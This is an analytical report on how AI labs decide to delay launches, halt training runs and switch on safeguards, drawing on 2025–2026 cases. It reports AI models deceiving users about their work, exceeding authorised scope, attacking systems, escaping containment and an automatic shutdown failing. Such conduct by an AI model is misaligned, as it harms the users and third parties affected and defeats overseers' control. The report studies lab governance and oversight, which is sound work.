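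OpenAI also took advice from outside reviewers, including METR, on how it had carried out the hostile training. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. It released the model without acting on the other three. That's fairly good evidence that the reviewers influenced the tests but couldn't block the launch, unless they had privately agreed to drop those three.

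The June delay is a useful comparison because it involved the same model and the same speaker, but the stated reason wasn't safety. It affects the reading of the July delay in two opposite ways. The model's date had already slipped once for other reasons, so another slip is less surprising on the readiness map. But Altman had also shown he would give a product reason for a late product. If safety were his standard excuse, he could have used it in June. Suppose an outsider had guessed that OpenAI blames safety for 40% of its product delays, and gave that guess the weight of five past cases. June adds only one case, so it would lower the estimate only to about 33%.

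The June delay also shows that many people can postpone a launch. If Altman's account is true, a research team delayed the launch without any power to block it, by finding an improvement that everyone wanted to include. In July, the safety testers may also have changed the date without any power to stop Altman, by telling him something that changed his mind.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

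OpenAI planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

Jain gave Zeff two reasons in an interview. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning that it would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe. But it was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

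Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and Jain explained the result to the public. Somebody between them made the decision, but the reports attribute it only to the company. Zeff writes that OpenAI is scrapping the release, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI "has chosen not to release" the model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, refers to a "seemingly unilateral decision", but he is complaining that a private company made it without any government involvement and doesn't suggest that one person acted alone.

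Outside experts were no better informed. The Science Media Centre collected comments the next day in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the cancellation but added that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made". Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, also supported the cancellation, and noted that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

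Altman announced the delays in 2025, while Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the cancellation in 2026. This change of speaker is weak evidence that safety staff had gained power, because Jain was the obvious person to explain test results on deception, whoever had acted on them. Her interview would be better evidence of her authority if she had said that she or her team had refused to approve the launch.

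OpenAI's written procedure doesn't show who made the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. The Preparedness Framework involves the Safety Advisory Group mainly when a model may reach a capability threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the next model, assesses preparedness in the same three areas as the gpt-oss assessment: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model doesn't cross a threshold in any of these areas by becoming less honest about its work. The group may still have considered the problem, since OpenAI had already rated the first Astra as critical for cyberattack ability, and a model skilled at hacking is harder to safeguard if it exceeds its instructions. But the decision could also have come from Jain's department, or from an ordinary launch meeting that no published framework describes. If a safety body did block GPT-6.1 Astra, it may have been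 one that outsiders' accounts of OpenAI's decision-making omit.

On the blocking map, researchers found the regressions, a safety body refused to let the model go, and leadership gave way even though it still wanted the October launch. The plan to launch within days or weeks is some evidence for this, because it shows that leadership had recently wanted the release. The two maps differ on whether leadership still wanted it after reading the test results. On the chief-executive map, it did not. Altman, or someone he had designated, saw that the model was worse than its predecessor on two measures that had become embarrassing for the company, and dropped it.

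The safety problem in this case was also a product problem, whereas on the readiness map safety is usually a cover for some other problem with the product. Codex users want to know whether the program really ran the tests it reports, and they don't want it to sign up for outside services without asking. A product manager with no interest in catastrophic risk could have rejected GPT-6.1 Astra on those grounds alone. Jain's explanation can therefore be entirely truthful and still fit all three maps.

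The standard the model failed also sounds more like one for product quality than a fixed limit on danger. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which was already public and far from safe. Jackson reports that on the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. OpenAI may have applied a rule that a new model must not be worse than the last one, which would need no special safety body to enforce it.

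Jackson gives some reasons to doubt that OpenAI scrapped the launch as a publicity stunt. He expected people to say that it was one, since talk of danger makes a model sound powerful and might excite investors and the public. But many people who work on AI sincerely believe that it is dangerous, and there were signs that investors were reacting badly to the talk of safety problems, which OpenAI would have noticed. The timing was also awkward. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) points out that the news came a day before DevDay, the company's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic in response.

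These costs make it implausible that OpenAI gave up a good model to get attention, but publicity may still have influenced how the company handled the news. Jain's interview appeared in the first report, so OpenAI had evidently decided to explain itself before the story came out. A company that has already decided not to release a model will naturally prefer the explanation that makes it look best.

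Investor pressure is harder to test as an explanation because it could have worked in either direction. Shareholders who feared losing customers to Anthropic would have wanted the launch, while those who feared another incident would have wanted the company to wait. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face and accessed Australian government medical data, and the company apparently didn't tell officials about the medical data for weeks. If a second group of models had misbehaved while customers were using them, OpenAI could have expected lawsuits and angry legislators. That risk would have given Altman a strong commercial reason to want what the safety staff wanted, and neither side would have had to overrule the other.

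OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. It published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The card includes a page on "blocker deception", so OpenAI evidently continued to test for dishonesty. Customers got the new version two and a half to seven weeks later than they would have got GPT-6.1, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have launched. For users, the cancellation caused a delay of similar length to the postponement of the open-weight model.

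What followed is consistent with a safety body setting a condition that OpenAI then met, with Altman asking for a better version, or with engineers skipping a poor release and moving on to the next. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know what standard GPT-6.2 Astra had to meet and whether someone had written it down before the results came in. If the testers had fixed the standard in September and the company couldn't relax it in November, that would be real evidence of the power to block a launch.

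### Anthropic's announcement of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law on frontier AI and describes what Anthropic had already done in the same spirit. The essay covers several separate decisions, although news reports concentrated on a six-week delay.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial and most general stage of training, for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Amodei's paragraph about the delay. Amodei writes that neither a safety or security incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by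 January.

Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers (programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm) fell short of what more capable models require. It had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It will now wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve future ones.

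Only the pause on general releases is a blocked launch in the usual sense, and it received the least attention. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's remarks on releases and internal use but presents the six weeks as a delay to the model's release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, treats the six-week delay as separate from releases. An outsider who relied on Johnson's report would expect a launch in January, but January is the earliest that training could start. The release pause has no stated length, and in the passage on it Amodei doesn't say which launches slipped or when they were scheduled, so an outsider can't measure the delay.

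These passages also don't identify who decided. Amodei introduces the higher standard for training with "We recently decided" and also uses "we" for the release pause. Under the policy in force since July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions, and the officer has to approve those about deployment. If the blocking map is right, the officer or the staff who build the classifiers refused to approve the launches, and Amodei later described their refusal as the company's choice. If the chief-executive map is right, he made the choice himself as part of the slowdown he had been advocating since September.

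The essay slightly favours the chief-executive map, at least for the measures as a whole. Constantin reports that Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical employees from capabilities to safety and security, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. A safety officer with a veto over launches could hardly have ordered that. Amodei also calls the measures voluntary steps "which we hope to formalize over time", which suggests that leadership chose them and no existing rule required them. But a safety officer could still have stopped the launches earlier for narrower reasons, and Amodei could have included the result in his essay afterwards.

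However, Anthropic had announced a few weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. After examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) mentions this finding in its report on the delay. Crossing a threshold could have obliged staff to review security whether or not Amodei wanted to slow down. His account of a voluntary choice would then be truer of the stricter standard than of the decision to review security.

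The readiness map applies differently to each decision. Classifiers are part of Anthropic's product, so a launch without adequate ones is in a sense unfinished, much as GPT-6.1 Astra was. The training delay is more suspicious. On LessWrong, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its computing power on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up little by delaying and only relabeled a normal gap to make it sound better.

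Amodei's description doesn't exclude this. He says that Anthropic moved the start from November to January, but a reader can't check whether the November date was firm. His word "primarily" also allows for other reasons. Still, other commenters gave reasons to doubt that the pause was fake. One thought that Anthropic would lose the trust it had and gain very little by faking it. Another, replying to Archimedes, expected that someone would blow the whistle. The transfer of senior researchers is harder to explain as part of an ordinary training cycle, since it takes people away from improving the next model.

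Anthropic stood to gain from announcing the decisions, whatever had caused them. In the essay, Amodei explains a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and the others copy it to compete for staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them. The strategy only works if people hear about the practice. He also presents the company's actions as showing that it believes in the rules he wants Congress to adopt. An outsider should therefore expect Anthropic to publicise almost any delay it can credibly link to safety, so the publicity is weak evidence about how the delay came about.

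Another LessWrong commenter was suspicious because the new Congress also takes its seats in January. That might explain when Amodei published his essay, but it does little to explain why engineers thought the classifiers weren't good enough. Investors may also have had an influence. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced. A single day's rise can have many causes, and Amodei couldn't have counted on a rise beforehand. At most, it shows that the delay didn't obviously hurt the share price, which may make later delays easier to justify to shareholders.

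Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical of Amodei's claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or its lead for the sake of its mission. He grants that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. He adds that some choices, good and bad, are forced on the company in ways that aren't obvious from outside. This is a problem for the chief-executive map. If a security weakness or a shortage of computing power left Amodei with no acceptable alternative, he had little choice in the decision he signed.

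Anthropic had already delayed a model on safety grounds before the announcement. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months. That is longer than any of the OpenAI delays described above, and it makes it harder to see the November measures as a gesture for the new Congress. But like the announcement, this account came from Amodei, who was defending the company's record. A second account from him can show that Anthropic has a habit of waiting, but an outsider would need to hear from somebody else to learn whether he was ever overruled.

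### What the cases support together

There is good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic can hold back a model they had planned to release soon, even when a competitor stands to benefit. Commercial pressure does not always carry a launch through, since OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its own conference. But the evidence covers only fairly short delays. The open-weight model came out three weeks late, a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra arrived within seven weeks, and even Mythos was held back for only four months. Neither company permanently gave up a line of models in any of these cases, and a body that can delay a launch by three weeks might be unable to delay one by a year.

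The cases are much less informative about who holds this power. None of the accounts shows Altman or Amodei still wanting a launch that a safety body opposed, which is the only situation that would distinguish the blocking map from the chief-executive map. They describe a plan to launch, then bad news or a stricter standard, then a decision to wait, but not what each person wanted in between. Combining the cases doesn't supply this information, because every case lacks it. Pooling them as evidence for one map would also be a mistake, since a strong safety officer at Anthropic is not evidence about the Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI.

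A few documents could change this. For the open-weight model, it would help to have the request for more tests, including its date and sender. If the Safety Advisory Group made that request while Altman was still telling staff to prepare for the July launch, we would learn a good deal about who can block a launch. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the most useful record would be any proposal for a restricted launch, such as one limited to a few trusted customers, and the name of the person who rejected it. For Anthropic, it would be the Responsible Scaling Officer's decision on one of the delayed launches, along with anything Amodei wrote about that launch the week before.

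## What do halted training runs show about who can stop work inside a lab?

Indecision at a lab delays a launch, which needs someone's approval, but it lets a training run continue, because a run that has started goes on until someone ends it. A safety body can block a release by withholding its approval, but to stop a run, someone has to notice a problem, work out which run is causing it, and end that run.

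Decisions to halt a training run also have to be made much faster than decisions to launch. An executive can think about a launch for a week, but an agent that reaches the internet during training may do damage within hours, perhaps at a weekend, when the people available will be engineers on call. The chief executive may have formal authority over the run, but in practice whoever is awake and has the access needed to end it will decide.

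Published frameworks offer little guidance on this. The Preparedness Framework's procedure of reports, a recommendation and a decision suits a launch. Its call for a halt at the critical level depends on a judgement about what a model can do, which may take days. OpenAI put its emergency rule in a blog post instead, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Under this rule, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

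On paper, this gives fairly junior staff a strong power, since the work stops unless someone can prove it is safe to continue. But OpenAI's technical report, published eight days later on 26 August, still listed "decision rights" over pausing work and approving its restart among the things the company would clarify. So before August, OpenAI's staff may not have known exactly who could stop a run.

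### OpenAI's pauses from July to October 2026

News reports usually count two pauses. For example, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story published by KQED, calls the September pause the second in three months. OpenAI's own accounts describe more than two stops, and the stops differed in what they covered.

| What stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
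|---|---|---|
| Runs of the cybersecurity test that led to the Hugging Face break-in | From 17:37 UTC on 19 July; OpenAI had blocked all new launches of the test by 20 July | No date given |
| Use of frontier models in research clusters, where they could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet | Immediately after the incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | No date given; announced on 18 August | After two weeks |
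| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold by 18 August | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Many Astra and cybersecurity workloads | During August | Case by case, after moving to more secure systems |
| One training run | 20 September | Never; OpenAI planned a fresh run |
| All other training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Between 20 and 25 September | By 23 October |

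The list shows why the sources disagree about when the first pause began. The Associated Press puts it in July, when OpenAI stopped the test runs and restricted its research clusters. Most other reports put it in August, when the company announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI "would pause" some training, as if the two weeks were still to come, but OpenAI's post that day describes the pause in the past tense.

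The tense of OpenAI's post matters for working out who decided. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, the pause had begun by 4 August. That is before 7 August, when OpenAI says it found that Astra might be at the critical level, so the framework's rule for that level can't have prompted the pause, although early test results might have. This weakens one explanation for the August events, that staff were simply following the framework. However, this hoop test depends on the tense of one verb, and the explanation would survive if the pause was still in its final days when OpenAI wrote the post.

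Accounts also differ on which models the pause affected. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, wrote that OpenAI had paused training for Astra, while OpenAI referred to its latest models intended for deployment. The two descriptions are compatible if Astra was the main such model. Neither includes the largest run, which OpenAI called "planned". As far as an outsider can tell, that run had not begun, so nobody halted it. It resembles a blocked launch more than an emergency stop, and whoever kept it on hold had weeks to consider the decision.

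Fortune (2026) described the August measures as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, disclosed an earlier, smaller pause. The company had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw it fail in new ways, then restored limited access after adding safeguards. Such pauses probably happen more often than outsiders hear about.

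OpenAI announced the September pause on Friday the 25th. Four weeks later it announced that training had resumed, with internet access barred, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models had restarted. The pause lasted about twice as long as the one in August. It also overlapped with the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, although a lab can decide whether to release a finished model separately from whether to continue training.

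### The alert of 20 September

OpenAI's September pause followed an incident on Sunday 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot that should have been out of bounds. By OpenAI's timings, as reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

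This is about as close as an outsider gets to a timed test of a lab's chain of control. The table compares it with OpenAI's response in July, using times from the company's technical report.

| Step | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| From the agents reaching the internet to the alert | More than 11 days, counted from 8 July, when they regained access | 15 minutes |
| From the alert to the stop | 5 hours 34 minutes until staff began stopping runs | About two and a half hours |

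Detection improved greatly. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it set up after July would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. Stopping improved much less, and the July responders also had a harder job. Their alert concerned unusual account activity, which they had to trace to the test before they could stop anything, whereas the September monitor tracked the training run itself.

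If the 30-minute rule applied, the September response was also slow by OpenAI's own standard, since the responders should have paused the run two hours earlier than they did. The rule may not have applied, because OpenAI reserves it for the most severe alerts. 吴 (2026) wrote in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a report for Chinese state television, that OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones.

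The alarm worked but the automatic stop didn't, and somebody ended the run by hand before OpenAI announced any wider decision. 吴 attributes both the acknowledgement and the manual stop to a human review team. That would put effective authority over a single run well below the chief executive. However, 吴's account is a translated summary of OpenAI's report, and it doesn't rule out a call to somebody senior between the acknowledgement and the stop.

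We don't know what happened during the two and a half hours. The person who acknowledged the alert may have lacked permission to end an expensive run and had to find someone who could give it. OpenAI's August report let paged responders end experiments, so this explanation works only if the alert fell outside the rule or staff didn't yet trust the rule enough to use it. Staff may well need more than four weeks to start using a new power they have been given in writing.

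Lack of knowledge would explain the delay just as well. The responder might have needed time to establish whether the agent had got out, or might have believed that the run was already over because an automatic system was supposed to end it. In the second case, the controller would, in Leveson's terms, have had a false belief about the process, and more authority would not have helped. The automatic stop was probably quite new. OpenAI wrote in late August that it was still working on a way to terminate evaluations when paged staff failed to respond, although a week later *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described an automatic pause as part of the new monitoring.

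The responder may instead have known what had happened and had permission to stop the run, but not thought it was urgent. It was a Sunday, and an agent that has contacted a chatbot is less alarming than one that has broken into another company.

A delay this long would be unsurprising under any of the three explanations, so its length hardly helps to choose between them. The response log would probably help more. If the responder needed permission, the log should contain a request to someone senior, and the run should have stopped soon after the reply. If the responder thought the run was over, the log should contain little activity until somebody noticed that it was still going. If the responder saw no urgency, the log might contain a note to deal with it later.

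### Outside disclosure or internal detection

If a lab stops work because its own staff found a problem, those staff were able to reach someone who could act. If it stops only after outsiders find out, staff may have had no way to reach such a person, or they may have asked for a stop and been overruled. The power to stop work would then lie with leaders who respond to public embarrassment.

The order of events in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) favours internal detection as the reason responders stopped the July test runs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, apparently before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and responders began stopping runs that day. The company did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, so the responders acted before they knew that their employer was at the centre of a public scandal.

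All of these dates come from OpenAI. By its own account, the company took four days after the victim went public to recognise that its own agents were responsible. If OpenAI had invented the sequence, it would probably have chosen a more favourable one. The dates make it plausible that security staff could stop an evaluation on their own authority, although they don't rule out a quick call to an executive that afternoon.

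The August pause is harder to explain, because by then everyone knew about the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Yet its post that day opens by naming the incident and the evidence about Astra as the two developments behind its concern. Altman gave a third reason when he told Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they pursued things their developers didn't intend. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he also wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety.

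The government doesn't seem to have ordered the August slowdown. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Pressure from employees is another possible cause. More than 1,100 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan reports that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. If they were right, ordinary employees had an influence over training that no framework gives them. But Pachocki signed the letter too, and OpenAI endorsed it within hours, so the company's leaders may have needed little persuading.

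The news reports and OpenAI give different triggers for the September pause. According to KQED, the decision to halt came just hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) carries much the same Associated Press text, so it adds no independent support. OpenAI's incident report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), instead ties the pause to 20 September. OpenAI had argued that training was safe on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and the incident proved that assumption wrong. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, similarly attributes the pause to the August upgrades proving insufficient.

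The report also describes two separate decisions. OpenAI stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. The first step took a few hours and the second took up to five days, which suggests that different people were involved. Responders could presumably end a run, but suspending most of the company's frontier research seems like a decision for leadership.

An outsider could test the rival explanations with the date of that second decision. If leaders decided on the 21st and announced it on the 25th, the government websites did not influence the decision unless leaders already knew the story was coming. If they decided on the 25th, they had let similar training continue for five days after learning that their safety argument was wrong, and the prospect of bad publicity becomes a better explanation. OpenAI controlled when it published both the disclosures and the pause,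 so the gap of a few hours between them is weak evidence.

Anthropic's behaviour that summer shows that a lab's written policy can be a poor guide to whether it will stop training. In February 2026 the company had rolled back a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outran its controls. On 14 August it argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents reported in late July. It wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Before that disclosure, an outsider would have concluded that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had carried on training.

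Leaders at both companies evidently could stop training when they wanted to, whether or not a rule required it. Where no rule required a pause, they could also choose to keep training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, complained to Nolan about this discretion and called for predictable and verifiable pacing in place of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Restarting the work

Like an unreleased model, a stopped run stays as it is until somebody approves the next step. The person who can refuse a restart may therefore have more power than the engineer who ended the run. This will matter even more as stopping becomes automatic. Nolan reports that Anthropic has built a system that ends a task when it detects an attempted escape and then alerts a human, who only has to decide what happens next.

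OpenAI required itself to confirm that the gap was closed and carry out further adversarial testing before ending the September pause. According to its August report, the governance processes that reviewed its repairs after Hugging Face included the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. This suggests that both bodies had a role in the slower review after the emergency, but it doesn't show that either could have kept training stopped if Altman had wanted to resume.

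OpenAI had already restarted work too early once that summer. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. When the same kind of activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it didn't know the significance of what the team had seen. They had the affected service repaired, and the cybersecurity tests resumed, though the leaders could have kept them stopped. The agents broke into Hugging Face within a week. The internal team may not have been able to stop the tests in May, or may not have thought to try. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the technical report's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response"; the company's blog post used "should have".

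## What does switching on stronger safeguards show?

Most models that worry a lab's testers still reach the public, but with extra safeguards. Safety frameworks exist largely for these cases. If testers find that a model has reached a capability threshold, the lab should apply the matching safeguards even if they irritate customers, use a lot of computing power or delay the launch. An outsider who sees a lab apply these safeguards may therefore conclude that the framework binds its leaders and that the people who report the finding have some power over the launch.

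Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a strict version of this rule. To release a model under the baseline ASL-2 safeguards, the company had to show that the model was far enough below every threshold. If it couldn't, Anthropic promised to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, which meant upgrading to ASL-3 and checking that the model didn't need even stronger safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the evidence was good enough. The policy doesn't specify whether both had to agree, but if they did, the officer could bring in ASL-3 just by remaining unconvinced. The officer could also order a full assessment of a model that would otherwise have skipped one.

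### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company hadn't determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but couldn't rule it out.

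The model clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and did better on tests about acquiring viruses. Some outside specialists who tried to get dangerous help from it said it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, launched the same day, improved less and stayed under ASL-2. Anthropic could have applied ASL-3 to both models if it had wanted it mainly for show, so treating them differently is some evidence that the test results mattered. But Sonnet 4 was also the cheaper model for everyday use, so its false alarms would probably have bothered more people.

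The new safeguards against misuse relied mainly on classifiers, language models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful content. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses and generated artificial examples of each. The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's defences. In a separate report on whether the safeguards were enough, Anthropic said it was most concerned about jailbreaks that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. The company also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and exempted some vetted customers from the classifiers.

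Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. For example, employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed.

These measures were a fairly small burden for Anthropic, which expected a moderate increase in computing costs and false alarms on a narrow range of traffic. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company could also return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

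Anthropic did much of the work well before the launch. It wrote that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it had decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections whether or not it had found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them early. It had tested the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by offering rewards for jailbreaks, and outside auditors had reviewed its first design for the security controls.

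This chronology is evidence against the simplest account, in which tests of Opus 4 led to the safeguards. If the report is right, Anthropic decided up to three months before the launch to apply them, based on a forecast. In its launch announcement, the company gave a slightly different history, in which it had only "anticipated" the step in February and made the decision in the lead-up to Opus 4. The announcement is also ambiguous about whether the company had a choice. Anthropic described ASL-3 as required for any model not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold, but also wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". Both descriptions could be true if Anthropic chose early to apply safeguards that the policy would later have required.

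A binding rule could still explain the early decision. A lab that expects to be bound has a strong reason to prepare, because a bad test result would otherwise delay its launch. On this reading, the rule had most of its effect in February, when it led the lab to put staff and money into safeguards, and little was left to decide in May.

One small detail supports this reading. Anthropic's policy said it expected meeting the ASL-3 security standard to take roughly 5–10% of employees, and the company reported that 5.2% worked in security and "security-adjacent" roles. A figure just above the bottom of that range makes more sense if leaders were trying to satisfy a rule than if they just wanted strong security. However, this is a single number, and it depends on which jobs count as security-adjacent.

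The activation report attributes the decision to "we". The policy, which had taken effect only eight days before the launch, gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. An outsider who names them as the decision-makers is relying on the policy rather than on anything observed in May.

### ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and that several small improvements could together take a model past it.

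The evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But the agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about laboratory work with viruses. Seven experts who tried it thought it could help graduate students who had laboratory experience a good deal, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. Since the High threshold is about novices, OpenAI's leaders could have made a respectable case that the agent was below it and avoided the safeguards, but they switched them on anyway.

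The Safety Advisory Group recommended the High treatment and later found the safeguards sufficient, so we know more about the advice here than in Anthropic's case. We still don't know what would have happened if the group had made an unwelcome recommendation.

OpenAI had also spent more than a year preparing for biological and chemical risks. In its system, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which checks whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI accepted false alarms to miss less. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable.

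Before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched them all and wrote that it would share the updated system with the institute for further testing, so the launch apparently did not have to wait for the institute to finish. OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking as High too, but this adds little evidence because OpenAI already had the safeguards by then.

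Google's rule starts earlier because Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, and a governance body approves a response plan. The plan may delay the release until adequate safeguards exist.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction. Eight internal and seven external experts tested it on attack scenarios and estimated that it gave substantially more help than web searches with some parts of an attack. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) that it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. The company launched the model with answer filters,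 usage monitoring and the power to disable abusive accounts. Its security needed no change because it already met the level that the framework recommended.

Google's card is the most specific of the three about who decided. According to the card, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch and "made release decisions". The framework had listed this council only as one of several example bodies. But a map based on the card may already be out of date, because Google (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The forum may have replaced the council, or it may be a separate step.

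| Model | Finding | Stated certainty | Safeguards | Named decision-maker | Effect on launch date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | Classifiers for biological weapons; over 100 security controls | None in the report; the policy assigns the decision to the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None disclosed |
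| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Small improvement on models already close to High in biology | No definitive evidence of High capability | Two-stage monitoring of all traffic; account bans | OpenAI ("we"), on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | None disclosed |
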